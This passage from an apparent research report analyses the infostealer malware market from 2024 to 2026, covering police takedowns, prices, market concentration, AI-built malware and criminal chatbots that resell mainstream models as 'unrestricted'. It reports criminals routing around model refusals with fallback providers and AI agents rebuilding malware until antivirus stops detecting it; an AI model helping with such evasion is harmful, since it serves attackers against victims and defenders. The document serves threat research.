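The RedLine action didn't make Lumma the leader, because it took place in late October 2024 and can explain only the end of the 369% increase that ESET reported for June to November. Some customers did switch to Lumma. Rapid7 describes a log vendor who used Vidar, RedLine and StealC in 2024 and relied mainly on Lumma in 2025. META's fate is less clear. Recorded Future lists MetaStealer, a common name for META, as a new entry in its top ten for 2025, but an unrelated infostealer for Mac computers has the same name.

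Lumma declined after its takedown, although the takedown at first appeared to have failed. In August 2025 Recorded Future reported that the operators had rebuilt their servers within days, and it saw no sign of affiliates leaving or of a viable alternative. In the second half of the year, however, ESET's detections fell from over 60,000 to fewer than 9,000, and Lumma managed only two brief comebacks. The booters that returned after the 2022 seizures had also lost most of their visitors.

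The police action also made Lumma more expensive to run. Before May 2025, its operators hid their servers behind Cloudflare, a company many legitimate websites use. Afterwards, they relied increasingly on hosting companies suspected of tolerating crime, and spread the servers across several of them.

The takedown may not account for the whole 86% fall. ESET's detections of fake CAPTCHA pages, one of Lumma's main routes to victims, fell even further, from over 1.6 million to under 60,000. If Lumma's affiliates ran most of those pages, the takedown caused this drop too, but if other people ran them, Lumma lost a distribution channel for a separate reason. Lumma's developer had also told an interviewer in January 2025 that the business might close towards the end of the year, though Recorded Future noted in March 2026 that it hadn't closed.

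*Vidar Infostealer Tops the Chaotic Cybercrime Market After Lumma’s Collapse* (2026) dates the exposure of Lumma's alleged staff to between August and October 2025 and attributes it to the authorities. The attribution is doubtful, since Recorded Future lists the exposure separately from police pressure, and a rival or a former colleague could have been responsible. Whoever was responsible, the exposure gave affiliates a new reason to avoid Lumma. ESET's half-yearly figures can't separate this effect from that of the May takedown.

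Rhadamanthys grew from about 5% of infostealer control servers to around 30% in 2025, and Recorded Future thinks this growth helped attract the police. ITPro's *Europol hails triple takedown with Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, and Elysium sting operations* gives its price as $300 to $500 a month and reports that its operator had apparently been stealing from affiliates. Customers who paid more than Lumma's basic price were still exposed to the hidden cheating that forum buyers have long worried about.

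Meduza's decline is harder to attribute to the police. Its share of the infostealer control panels Recorded Future found fell from more than 40% in 2024 to about 5% in 2025. Recorded Future suggests that the arrest of three suspected developers in Russia may be the reason, but the arrests came in late October, too late to explain such a low share for the whole year.

StealC was harder to shut down than Lumma because affiliates did their own hosting instead of relying on a central network, though this also made it less convenient. ESET has identified 73 clusters of StealC activity since March 2025, each built around a few servers and often just one. Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* gives the totals for the June 2026 operation, which also recovered 27 million stolen logins. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*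 (Otto, 2026) reports the November seizures. Either the affiliates had rebuilt in those five months or the police had missed some servers in June.

### Vidar and the newer names

Police removed or weakened the two largest sellers in 2025, which gave newcomers an unusually good opening. Yet much of the business went to Vidar, which had been on sale since 2018. If cheap code were enough to compete, dozens of small sellers might have divided the market instead.

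In 2025, Vidar ranked fourth among infostealers, behind Lumma, Acreed and Rhadamanthys, according to SecurityWeek. In the first two months of 2026, it accounted for over 73% of infected computers. CyberMaterial attributes the rise to both the takedowns and a major upgrade, Vidar 2.0. Arete says the new version has a builder that makes each copy different to help it avoid detection. Some affiliates had previously paid a crypter seller for this kind of disguise, which the Vidar subscription now included.

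RedLine had 56% of the market in 2022 by Cyberint's count, Lumma dominated the log market in 2024, and Vidar led in early 2026. These findings come from different data, but they suggest that the market stayed concentrated even as its leader changed. We might expect such changes when success attracts the police. The continued concentration favours Sutton's theory over Salop's, at least for the top of the market.

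Vidar's lead may have been brief, or may depend on where researchers look. Securitricks' *May 2026 Infostealer Trend Report* (2026) ranks ACR, Remus and Lumma as the most common infostealers, using data mainly from illegal software downloads and email campaigns. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists Vidar, StealC and Lumma as the leaders in the first half of 2026, but counts clones such as Remus with Lumma.

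The next table lists the main products of this period. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Product | First seen | Monthly price | Code ancestry | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vidar | By October 2018 | $300 (2023 and 2026) | Arkei | Among the leaders in early 2026 |
| Lumma | August 2022 | $250 to $1,000 | Probably Mars and Arkei | Much reduced, but still in use in May 2026 |
| Rhadamanthys | August 2022 | $250 (2022); $300–500 (2025) | — | Collapsed after November 2025 |
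| StealC | February 2023 | $300, or $1,000 for six months | Vidar, Raccoon, Mars and RedLine | Still had servers in November 2026 |
| Acreed | By February 2025 | — | — | Second most successful of 2025 |
| SalatStealer | By August 2025 | — | — | Many users within months |
| ACR | By 2025 | — | — | Among the leaders in May 2026 |
| Aura | — | — | — | On sale as a service |
| Remus | By May 2026 | — | Possibly Lumma | Among the leaders in May 2026 |
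| VOLTA | By November 2026 | — | — | New |
| Lunex | By December 2026 | — | — | Active |

Acreed is the best example of a newcomer that succeeded. It appeared about three months before the Lumma takedown, and its use rose sharply afterwards. It therefore already existed when the opportunity arose, as Eternity did when Raccoon paused in 2022.

ReversingLabs' *Infostealers highlight malware-as-a-service trend* describes Remus as a potential new Lumma variant. It could be the work of the old team under a new name, or of someone who bought or stole the code. If Lumma descends from Arkei and Remus from Lumma, the code has survived for eight years under at least four names, though little of the original may remain. ThreatDown's *Lunex Stealer adds a new delivery route* (2026) shows that lesser-known products were still being developed at the end of the year.

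### Entry, lifetimes and prices since 2023

Flashpoint tracks a little over 30 active infostealers, and Cyberint counted more than 20 new ones in 2022. If about 20 a year kept arriving and the total stayed at 30, the average product would last a year and a half. If AI had doubled the number of arrivals and the total stayed the same, the average would be nine months. Nobody seems to have published a count of launches for 2025 or 2026 that would show whether arrivals doubled, and SecurityWeek warns that an exact number is probably meaningless because people constantly copy and modify existing products.

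The lower ranks change quickly. Five of Recorded Future's top ten infostealers by number of servers in 2024 had dropped off the list a year later, as had at least six of the top ten by number of control panels. One of those that dropped off was GlorySprout, a suspected Taurus clone that researchers had examined as recently as March 2024. But Recorded Future says it had already found the market highly fluid in earlier assessments, and it adds new products to its tracking every year, which pushes older ones down the list.

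The leading products do not appear to leave the market any sooner than they did before 2023. From March 2023 to November 2026, Vidar, RedLine, Lumma, Rhadamanthys and StealC spent a combined 165 months on the market before their first takedown or the end of the period. Police acted against four of them, so treating each takedown as an exit gives a hazard of 4/165, or 2.4% a month, compared with 2.3% for the years before 2023. Both samples favour successful products, and the new estimate is if anything too high, because Lumma and StealC carried on after their takedowns. The cause of exit did change, since police had ended none of the earlier products whose fate is known.

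Prices rose from a median of $200 for established products before 2023. In 2025 or 2026, the cheapest monthly plans of Vidar, StealC and Rhadamanthys each cost about $300, and Lumma's cost $250. Vidar's price stayed at $300 for three years, and ESET found that StealC's had changed only slightly since its launch. Amadey, which installs other malware, has cost $600 plus $50 for each new copy for nearly all the time since 2018.

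Some sellers discount these prices. Six months of StealC costs $1,000, or $167 a month. Upgrades such as Vidar 2.0 also give affiliates more for the same money. But the bottom of the market didn't get cheaper either, since the lowest price SecurityWeek reported, $60, is twice what Mint cost in 2022. It's hard to find the price competition that a wave of cheaply built products should bring.

### Affiliates who use several services

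One reason could be that affiliates don't have to choose a single infostealer. Recorded Future followed some Lumma affiliates for a year and found that several also used other infostealers. One, probably based in Mexico, used Meduza and Vidar as well as Lumma. Another used StealC, and a third had shown interest in two lesser-known products. Recorded Future didn't report what share of all affiliates do this, and the people it could trace may have been unusually active or careless.

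In the Salop model, each affiliate buys one subscription, so a seller who cuts the price takes customers from a neighbour. This may not happen if affiliates multi-home, meaning that they subscribe to more than one stealer. Suppose, using invented figures, that an affiliate earns $2,000 a month with Lumma, $1,800 with StealC and $2,500 with both, because some computers block one but not the other. StealC then adds $500 to what the affiliate earns with Lumma alone. The affiliate will pay up to $500 for StealC whether Lumma costs $250 or $100, so a price cut by Lumma wouldn't lose StealC this customer.

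Multi-homing therefore softens competition, but it also limits what each seller can charge. An affiliate who could use only StealC would pay up to $1,800 for it. If Lumma were also available, the affiliate would pay at most $500 for StealC. A third product that resembles both might add only $100, so its seller would have to charge very little while the first two kept their prices. Established products did keep their prices while many newcomers charged less, which fits this account and the earlier one about trust equally well. If enough good products arrived, each would add less to what the others offer, and even the leaders would have to cut their prices.

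Recorded Future suggests that affiliates also use several services to protect themselves against takedowns. For most of them, it would be cheaper to wait for a takedown and then switch. At a 2.4% monthly risk of a takedown, an affiliate who earns $5,000 a month and would lose one month's income loses an average of $120 a month, well below the price of a second $300 subscription. Only affiliates earning more than about $12,500 a month would gain from paying for a spare. Those who earn less but still use several services presumably expect a second infostealer to bring in more data.

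Some victims end up with several infostealers, or several copies of the same one. ESET found that the largest Amadey botnet installed about 14 programs at once on each computer, often including copies of Lumma belonging to different affiliates. The botnet's owners probably charged each affiliate for the installation. The affiliates then had the same stolen data to sell, which makes each log worth less, as the comparison with Mirai's botnets suggested.

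### Three vendors on one log market

The sale of logs can be even more concentrated than the sale of infostealers. Rapid7 counted more than 180,000 logs, usually priced at about $10, on one market in the first half of 2025. One vendor listed 38% of them, another 24% and a third 19%. These three shares alone give a concentration index of nearly 2,400, compared with about 410 for ransomware groups in late 2026.

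The cost of writing malware can't explain any of this, because vendors don't write it. Reputation is a likelier cause. The market rates vendors by the number of items they offer and by buyers' feedback, which helps those who already sell a lot. The ranking still changes. The vendor with 24% had been active only since about October 2024, and another who first appeared in January 2025 was soon in the top five. One of the three vendors who had dominated since 2021 fell to 0.23%, perhaps because the market's administrators had banned that vendor.

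This concentration makes Lumma's 92% look less impressive. If three people list four-fifths of the logs, an infostealer can dominate the market because a handful of customers chose it. The largest vendor used Vidar and StealC in 2024, then switched to Lumma, Rhadamanthys and Acreed. The second-largest used only Lumma, and the third moved from Vidar and StealC to Lumma. A few such decisions could raise or severely cut a product's share within months.

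The largest vendors also have little reason to care about the subscription fee. The leader listed about 11,400 logs a month, worth $114,000 at the asking price, and even Lumma's most expensive subscription would cost less than 1% of that. Such a vendor should care far more about how many logs a product collects and whether it will still work next month. But the leader may have bought many of the logs from others, who would have paid for the subscriptions themselves and may have cared more about price.

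### AI or policing

The timing suggests that police action drove these changes in the market. Lumma declined after the May 2025 takedown, and Vidar took over soon after police had acted against both of its largest rivals. No comparable change followed the release of a new coding assistant. Lumma's growth in 2024 coincided with rapid improvement in language models, but it came from more people using an existing product, and nothing in the record connects it with AI.

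The number of victims kept growing, which takedowns don't explain. Flashpoint counted 7.4 million infected devices and 1.7 billion stolen credentials in the first half of 2026, and estimates that infostealer activity rose 27% from the previous period. More affiliates, or busier ones, would explain the increase even if the cost of software hadn't changed. In the Salop model, more affiliates would also attract more sellers, so the new infostealers in 2026 aren't necessarily a result of cheaper code.

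The extra supply hasn't clearly lowered the price of logs. Machines on Genesis Market had a median asking price of $5 between 2019 and 2022, while a log on the market Rapid7 studied cost about $10 in 2025. Microsoft (2026) reports that logs usually sell for $10 to $50, but also cites some selling for as little as $2. AI may be supporting demand by making stolen data easier to use. The Hacker News' *New VOLTA Infostealer Uses Claude, Gemini, and Kimi AI to Rank Victims* (2026) describes malware that estimates what each victim's data is worth. Markovic's *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (2026) describes a market that lets buyers search for victims by job and employer.

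AI could still have lowered sellers' costs in ways these sources would not show. Recorded Future had not widely seen AI in criminal infrastructure by March 2026, but it looked mainly at servers, and an infostealer written with AI uses the same kind of server as any other. The developers of Vidar and StealC may well have used coding assistants for their frequent updates. If so, they seem to have kept the savings or spent them on better products, because subscribers paid the same as before.

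AI has also made takedowns cheaper. Before the June 2026 operation, Microsoft's investigators used its Copilot assistant to analyse StealC and Amadey and find the addresses of their control servers. This helps against a product like StealC, which has many small networks that investigators would otherwise have to work through one by one. If police can act more often on the same budget, infostealers could become shorter-lived, even if AI does nothing for their sellers.

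## Malware written with AI and how far costs have fallen

Finished malware rarely shows how much of it AI wrote, according to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). Most well-documented cases come from AI companies that checked their customers' records, or from criminals who left working files on an open server. These cases leave out careful criminals, but they are the most direct evidence of how cheap malware has become to build.

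### A ransomware seller and a one-week framework

In January 2025 a seller based in Britain began advertising ransomware on criminal forums. Anthropic (2025) found that the seller had developed it with Claude and seemed unable to write or debug the encryption without the model's help. The seller asked $400 for the ransomware alone, $800 for a kit with a control console and $1,200 for a crypter. Anthropic banned the account. It doesn't report how long development took or whether the seller made any sales.

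These prices don't suggest that the seller passed any savings on to customers. The cheap ransomware that Sophos found in 2023 and early 2024 had a median price of $375, slightly below the price of the AI-built program. The crypter cost three times as much as the ransomware it would disguise, which fits the earlier evidence that buyers value evasion more than code.

Without AI, someone who can't program has to hire a developer. Crypter customers who tried to hire one offered at least $5,000 a month, so at $400 a copy the seller would have needed at least 13 sales to cover one month's pay. AI therefore makes it worthwhile to launch products that almost nobody will buy. Such a launch would add a seller to any count based on advertisements, but affiliates would hardly notice it.

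The developer of VoidLink was much more skilled. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes a malware framework for cloud servers, probably written by one person using a commercial coding assistant. The earliest planning document is dated 27 November 2025, and by 4 December the framework worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. Researchers know this because the developer left the plans and source code exposed online. When they gave the plans to a model, it produced similar code, which makes this account more credible.

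The table compares these two cases with three later ones.

| Case | Who built it | Time taken | On sale? | Known buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware kits, 2025 | One seller, apparently unable to program them alone | Unknown | Yes, $400 to $1,200 | None reported |
| VoidLink, late 2025 | Probably one capable developer | About a week to a working version | No sale reported | None reported |
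| APT36's malware | An espionage group | New variants almost daily | No sale reported | None reported |
| Russian espionage tools, 2026 | A group with apparent state links | Rebuilt automatically after detection | No sale reported | None reported |
| Operation ASTERIX, 2026 | A cryptocurrency fraudster | Unknown | No sale reported | None reported |

Only the British seller is known to have offered a product to other criminals. That may partly be because security companies take a strong interest in spies and investigate them more. It could also mean that AI helps attackers make their own tools more than it helps people sell tools to others.

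### Estimating the saving

An AI model wrote VoidLink's plan, which divides the project among three teams and presents it as 30 weeks of work. Nobody knows whether human teams would have needed that long. If they had, one person doing the work in a week would have saved about 99% of the labor, even with only one programmer in each team.

Pandemiya, a banking trojan from 2014, is a better baseline. Its lone developer took nearly a year to write 25,000 lines, or about 500 a week. VoidLink's developer produced 176 times that many lines in a week.

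Counting lines of code overstates the gain, because AI tends to write more code for the same job. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers of legitimate software. Those who started using AI agents that work alongside them changed 8.4 times as many lines but published only 1.2 times as many releases, so lines per release rose about sevenfold. If AI inflated VoidLink's line count to the same degree, its developer worked about 25 times as fast as Pandemiya's and needed 96% less time for the same work.

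A first working version also isn't ready to rent out. VoidLink's developer kept adding components after the first week, and people still had to do the testing. If getting it ready for sale took seven more weeks, the total would be eight weeks, compared with about 50 for Pandemiya, or 84% less time. Both figures compare two very different programs. A typical malware developer probably saves less time, since VoidLink attracted attention because it was exceptional, and its developer started from a small existing codebase.

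The exact size of the saving has little effect on the number of sellers. If build cost is 23% of fixed costs, the earlier estimate for an original infostealer, then in the Salop model a saving of 84% raises the number of sellers by 11%, and a saving of 96% raises it by 13%. Code that cost nothing would raise it by 14%. Better measurements of coding speed would therefore barely change the forecast, but a large fall in upkeep cost would change it more.

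### Whether AI makes evasion cheaper

The best evidence on maintaining malware comes from an espionage case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware. If they did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. People stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. Crypter sellers repeatedly do the same checking and rebuilding by hand.

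Anthropic concludes that AI has, "at least in theory", pushed the cost of this contest back onto defenders. It doesn't say how long the rebuilt tools stayed hidden or what the agents cost to run. The case still counts against Hughes and colleagues' doubts about AI-assisted evasion, but a state-backed group can probably do things that a two-person infostealer business can't. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones.

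If ordinary sellers learn to do the same, the savings could be large, since a crypter can cost an affiliate far more than the infostealer itself. But they may not last, because rebuilding a program changes how it looks more than what it does. Defenders can respond by watching for suspicious behaviour, as Varonis' *Dolphin X Stealer Targets 300+ Apps and Profiles Users with AI* (2026) recommends.

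APT36 relied on the quantity of its AI-written malware, though people still did the hacking by hand. The security company Bitdefender calls this malware "vibeware" and says the aim is to exhaust defenders. IT Brief Australia reports that new variants appeared almost daily and that several had coding flaws or unfinished logic. The group put more than one program on each victim's computer so that it would keep access if a defender removed one.

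There is no good evidence that this wore defenders down. Computer Weekly repeats Bitdefender's view that the approach effectively resets the baseline for many traditional security tools, but neither gives a detection rate or a count of the extra hours defenders worked. In principle, using several programs could help either the attacker or the defender. If a computer has five of these programs and a defender has an independent 70% chance of finding each one within a month, there is an 83% chance that at least one survives the month. But the chance that the defender finds none of them is only 0.2%, and wiping the whole computer after the first find removes all five.

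Low-quality variants suit an espionage group such as APT36 better than a malware seller. A seller's infostealer does its work in about a minute, so a backup copy that survives for weeks adds little. Faulty copies would also drive away subscribers, which APT36 doesn't have.

AI is also reducing some other running costs. The Russian-speaking group used it to register web addresses and set up servers, and another criminal in Anthropic's 2026 report used Claude to develop an online shop for stolen payment cards. Some attackers don't pay for the AI. One activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen access keys, so the keys' owners were billed for the usage.

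### What happened to legal software

Researchers can study the effects of cheaper coding in the market for legitimate software, where they can count products and users. Demirer and colleagues compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, raised coding activity by about 180%. The number of projects rose by 50% and the number of releases by 30%.

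They also counted new apps in online stores.

| Store | New apps a month, earlier | New apps a month, 2026 | Early use of new apps | Share with very few users, through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 | About 100,000 | Roughly flat | Rose from 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 | About 60,000 | Roughly flat | Rose slightly |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 | About 13,000 | Fell, continuing an earlier decline | Rose from 18% to 31% |

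"Early use" means total ratings or downloads in the first three months. A fourth site, SourceForge, had no surge in new software. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or whether people don't find them.

They explain the gap between coding and releases with a chain of stages, each of which needs both the previous stage's output and some human work. If every quantity starts at 1, the fitted values give roughly

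y = (0.75x⁻³ + 0.25e⁻³)^(−1/3)

where y is a stage's output, x is the output of the stage before and e is human effort. If AI makes x unlimited and people work no harder, the first term disappears and y rises to 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. Free code would therefore raise the next stage's output by at most 59%. Five such stages separate a line of code from a release in the model, and by the end the gain is below 10%. Agents have done better than this because they also help with later stages. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, but it shows how a few jobs that still need people can absorb most of the saving.

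For malware, this implies more launches without many more infections. About 20 infostealers went on sale in 2022. If that number rose 30%, to 26 a year, the increase would probably not show up in the rough counts available. A bigger surge is also possible, since the monthly count in Apple's app store at least doubled. Even then, most of the new infostealers might have almost no subscribers.

The app figures are consistent with some newcomers succeeding. If the number of launches doubles while the share that finds an audience falls from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with an audience still rises by a third, although the same total use is divided among them. A similar change in malware would put some pressure on prices, but much less than the number of new names would suggest.

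### Where the comparison breaks down

An app store hosts a developer's product, collects the money and, to some extent, vouches for the developer. A malware seller has to arrange all of this, so turning finished code into sales ought to be harder than it is for an app developer. AI companies also ban criminals' accounts and train their models to refuse malicious requests, which are obstacles that legal developers don't face.

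Other differences suggest the opposite. Colleagues review much legal software before release, while a lone criminal can skip review and let customers find the faults. An app needs some of a user's limited attention, but an affiliate can easily run a second infostealer if it brings in more data. Affiliates also see within weeks whether a product makes money, so a good new product might stand out faster than a good app.

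A working app can go months without an update, but malware that antivirus programs have started to detect loses its value until somebody changes it. AI could therefore make a rented infostealer more valuable by speeding up its updates, even without new products or customers. StealC had 37 releases in three years, which suggests that there is plenty of this work to speed up.

App stores and public code sites also miss software that people write for themselves. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Yet purchased software's share of US investment grew, so customers haven't visibly abandoned sellers. Malo and colleagues point out that customers who build their own tools also have to check, host and maintain them.

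The same calculation applies to an affiliate, who can rent Vidar for $300 a month. A private infostealer that needed one week's work a month would cost about $415 at the wages in Conti's development budget, even if the first version were free. Most affiliates therefore have reason to keep renting. A vendor who lists more than $100,000 worth of logs a month could easily afford a private tool, and would no longer have to worry about the malware's seller secretly copying the logs or losing its servers to the police.

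Some criminals are already building their own tools. Rapid7's *Operation ASTERIX* (2026) found that a cryptocurrency fraudster had used AI assistants throughout a campaign and switched to another provider when one model began refusing requests. Anthropic also saw several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft group, using what seemed to be their own tools. Nobody knows whether any of these people would otherwise have rented malware. If many would have, sellers are already losing customers because of AI, as one might expect from Garg and Dev's argument.

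### Selling AI as a feature

Stealing data in bulk is easier than working out whose data is worth using, according to *The VOLTA infostealer*, a Talos Takes podcast from Cisco Talos. VOLTA automates the harder task. Fetterman (2026), in *Appraisal by AI*, describes a mature infostealer with an optional AI layer that sends information about each victim to a commercial language model. Along with the raw data, the malware's operator gets the model's profile of the victim and a list of the victim's assets ranked by how much money each could bring in.

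VOLTA also uses only other companies' services, so its developer has no servers for police to seize and, unlike Lumma's operators, no web addresses to keep replacing. But those companies can close the accounts, and their models may refuse the work. The developer evidently expected refusals and set up other models as fallbacks, which takes extra engineering work.

*AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the way VOLTA takes its settings suggests the developer sells access and makes a custom copy for each customer. If so, customers supply their own AI accounts and pay for the analysis. No price is known. According to *VOLTA Malware Steals Gmail and Discord Sessions* (Dutta, 2026), Talos did not track whether anyone has used VOLTA against real victims.

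Dolphin X, an infostealer that Varonis found on a criminal forum in July 2026, costs $80 a month for the basic plan and about $230 for the top one, according to TechRadar's *This devious malware scans over 300 apps to build an AI profile*. Its "AI Profiler" scores victims and sends a daily summary, and ThaiCERT's *New Dolphin X Malware Uses AI to Rank Victims* (2026) reports that only top-tier customers get it. The stronger options for making each copy look different also require a more expensive plan, so the difference of about $150 covers both AI and better evasion, and the price of each is unknown. Varonis examined only the customers' control panel, so it couldn't confirm that the profiler works as advertised.

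Even with these extras, the top plan costs less than the $300 that Vidar and StealC sellers charge. AI seems to help this seller charge some customers more than others, but it hasn't raised the price of an unproven product above that of established ones.

Dolphin X's lifetime licences cost $1,140 and $3,420, or 14 to 15 months' fees. RedLine's cost only six months' fees in 2023. At a monthly discount rate of 5%, lifetime access is worth about 14 months' fees if the product has a 2.3% chance of leaving the market each month, as the older infostealers did. If that chance were 20%, lifetime access would be worth only four months' fees. Dolphin X's seller is therefore asking buyers to believe the product will last, but a swindler would do the same.

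Logs are now sold with AI descriptions too. The market Markovic describes sells logs from $0.25 and requires a deposit of at least $100. One listing offered a log from a Canadian eye clinic for $10, with a note that the computer was probably at the front desk. That is no more than the usual price of a log on the market Rapid7 studied in 2025, so the description did not obviously raise the price. The security company Hudson Rock confirmed that some of the data was real and recent, but did not confirm that anyone had bought it.

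Sorting could still raise sellers' income without the increase showing up in price lists. Suppose a batch of 100 logs contains five worth $100 each to a buyer and 95 worth $2 each. The batch is worth $690, but if checking each log takes $2 of the buyer's time, the buyer will pay only $490, or $4.90 a log. If AI descriptions make checking almost free, the seller can charge up to $100 for each good log and $2 for each of the rest, and collect up to $690. The median price would then fall from $4.90 to $2, while the seller's income would rise by up to 41%.

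Sellers may not keep that gain for long. Any log market or infostealer developer can pay for the same commercial models, and buyers can use them to sort raw logs themselves. Once profiling becomes standard, sellers will have to offer it to keep their customers but won't be able to charge extra for it.

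## Criminal chatbots and forum sales since 2022

Infostealers such as VOLTA and Dolphin X include AI as an extra feature. Since 2023, other sellers have offered the AI itself through criminal chatbots, which are language-model services marketed to criminals as unrestricted. Customers hope to use them to write malware, phishing emails or fake websites. Most sellers put a new name and a payment page on somebody else's model instead of training their own, so the build cost was close to zero from the start. This market therefore gives some idea of what happens when almost anyone can launch a product.

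### Many names, eight models

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied 212 chatbots from 2023 that produced malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites on request. Only 14 were commercial services. The other 198 were projects open to anyone on Poe and FlowGPT, websites where people share chatbots they have set up. Between them, the 212 chatbots used eight underlying models, six of them from OpenAI or Anthropic. As with booters, the number of brands does not reliably indicate the number of independent producers.

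To find commercial services, Lin and colleagues collected 13,353 listings from nine forums and markets up to October 2023, including 25 advertisements for chatbots posted by 11 vendors. The first appeared in April 2023, six weeks after the first project on FlowGPT, and the number rose from two to 12 during July and August. Most of the vendors' accounts dated from after February 2023 and seemed to exist mainly to promote chatbots. A low build cost should produce a rapid influx of new vendors like this, but 11 is a small number, and some may have been established criminals using new names.

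Eight of the 14 services charged monthly fees of $65 to $199, with a median a little over $90. The seller of EscapeGPT advertised it as cheaper and better than WormGPT, the best-known product. Lin and colleagues compare these fees with the $399 price of a computer worm and conclude that chatbots are a cheaper source of malicious code. But a chatbot's customer still has to turn the code into a working program, which the worm's seller has already done.

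The next table adds two later products to the main ones from 2023. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Product | First seen | Price | Underlying model | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT and MakerGPT | April 2023 | 10 forum tokens each | — | Working in March 2024 |
| WormGPT | March or July 2023 | €109 a month | — | Original closed in 2023; others reuse the name |
| FraudGPT | July 2023 | €90 a month | — | Name still in use in 2026 |
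| XXXGPT | July 2023 | $90 a month | OpenAI | Working in March 2024 |
| WolfGPT | July 2023 | $150 once | OpenAI | Stopped working in January 2024 |
| Evil-GPT | August 2023 | $10 once | OpenAI | Stopped working in January 2024 |
| BadGPT | August 2023 | $120 a month | OpenAI | Website gone by March 2024 |
| EscapeGPT | August 2023 | $65 a month | Probably OpenAI | Website gone by March 2024 |
| BLACKHATGPT | August 2023 | $199 a month | — | Website still up in June 2024 |
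| Xanthorox | By 2025 | $300 a month | Probably Google and others | On sale in 2026 |
| KawaiiGPT | By November 2025 | Free | Several commercial models | Available in 2026 |

Several sellers charged around $90 a month, and Xanthorox costs as much as Vidar, a full infostealer service. These prices seem higher than the Salop model predicts, since a fixed cost near zero should push the price down to the cost of answering one more customer's questions. Free alternatives should also push prices down, and people used them heavily. The malicious projects on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, nearly three times the average for 100 popular ordinary projects.

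### What the money bought

Buyers may have paid these prices because they couldn't tell what they would get. Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free samples and seven by paying. They made three more payments, for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, but never received access. One of those three was the most expensive service in the study. Forum members reported similar experiences with WormGPT and FraudGPT. Ten payments are too few to estimate how common fraud was, but this looks like the ripper problem that Herley and Florêncio described in 2009.

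WormGPT still made money. Its two payment addresses received $28,325 in 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Lin and colleagues put this at about $16,000 a month, nearly three times what a team of three would have earned at Conti's wages. The seller's forum account dated from January 2021 and was older than any other vendor's in the study, which fits the earlier argument that an established name matters more than the product. Some buyers may have received nothing, because Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that WormGPT's creator shut it down in August 2023, a month before the last payment.

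Of the nine chatbots that Lin and colleagues tested in autumn 2023, four still worked by March 2024. Over about six months, that is an exit hazard of roughly 13% a month, which implies an average life of about eight months. The older infostealers had a hazard of 2.3%, but nine chatbots are too few for a firm comparison.

Three of the five failures happened on 4 January 2024, when OpenAI retired the old models behind WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT. Their sellers could presumably have switched to another model but didn't. Of the 25 advertisements, 24 stayed up, so a count of advertisements would have shown only one exit when more than half of the tested products had failed.

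The people behind an infostealer often outlasted its name, but the WormGPT name has outlived its creator's business by years. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a Trend Micro report on the market at the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho found many copycats and thought it very unlikely that any were connected to the original. Prices under the name have fallen steeply. The original cost €109 a month, and Unit 42 later found a "WormGPT 4" from $50. In 2026 the "official" WormGPT channel on Telegram announced that its latest version would be free, according to Computer Weekly's *The ‘year of AI’* (2026). But these are three different products, so their prices show what people will pay for the name more than how the cost of a given service changed.

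Xanthorox's seller claims to run an unrestricted model on private hardware, but Ciancaglini and Sancho found that Xanthorox most likely passes customers' requests to mainstream models. KawaiiGPT does much the same for free. Customers may pay Xanthorox's $300 fee for convenience or a promise of anonymity, or because they believe the seller's claim. Rapid7 reports that the most elaborate systems cost thousands of dollars, and that their value comes from the operator's reliability and how well they connect with other criminal tools. Operators still have to pay to maintain both, even if the model is free.

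Analysts disagree about whether the market has stabilized. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe consolidation around a few lasting sellers, with far fewer new brands than before. Six months later, Rapid7 found it volatile and full of short-lived rebrands and scams. Neither source reports how many sellers there are or how many have left. Both could be right if a few sellers last while smaller ones come and go, as happened with booters.

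### Counting posts

In June 2026 Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, presented a much more dramatic figure, a 39-fold rise in two months in posts about AI-powered crime tools. Its researchers counted 38 such posts in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026 across 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums and five specialised markets (Muncaster, 2026, in *Infosecurity Europe*).

Halcyon found virtually no mention of AI hacking tools before 2026, according to Computer Weekly, which is hard to believe because vendors were already advertising chatbots in 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Malicious AI tool mentions surge 200% across dark web channels in 2024* (2025) reports that KELA's count of such mentions tripled in a year. Flashpoint's *AI and Threat Intelligence* refers to more than 2.6 million AI-related posts in five months, or about 520,000 a month, which is about 350 times Halcyon's figure for February.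 These companies must be counting different things in different places. If Halcyon's sources changed, or if sellers moved to channels it already watched, its count could have jumped without any new products.

Even a consistent count of posts would not show how many sellers there are. A seller who posted the same advertisement once a day in 20 channels would make 560 posts in February, so three such sellers would produce more than Halcyon's entire total. Automation makes this easy, and Halcyon found that many sellers already use Telegram bots to handle orders and customer service. Posts can also come from would-be buyers or from people discussing the news. In Sophos' *AI in the underground*, a forum administrator describes a new AI-assisted tool in almost the same words as a public social media post from the day before.

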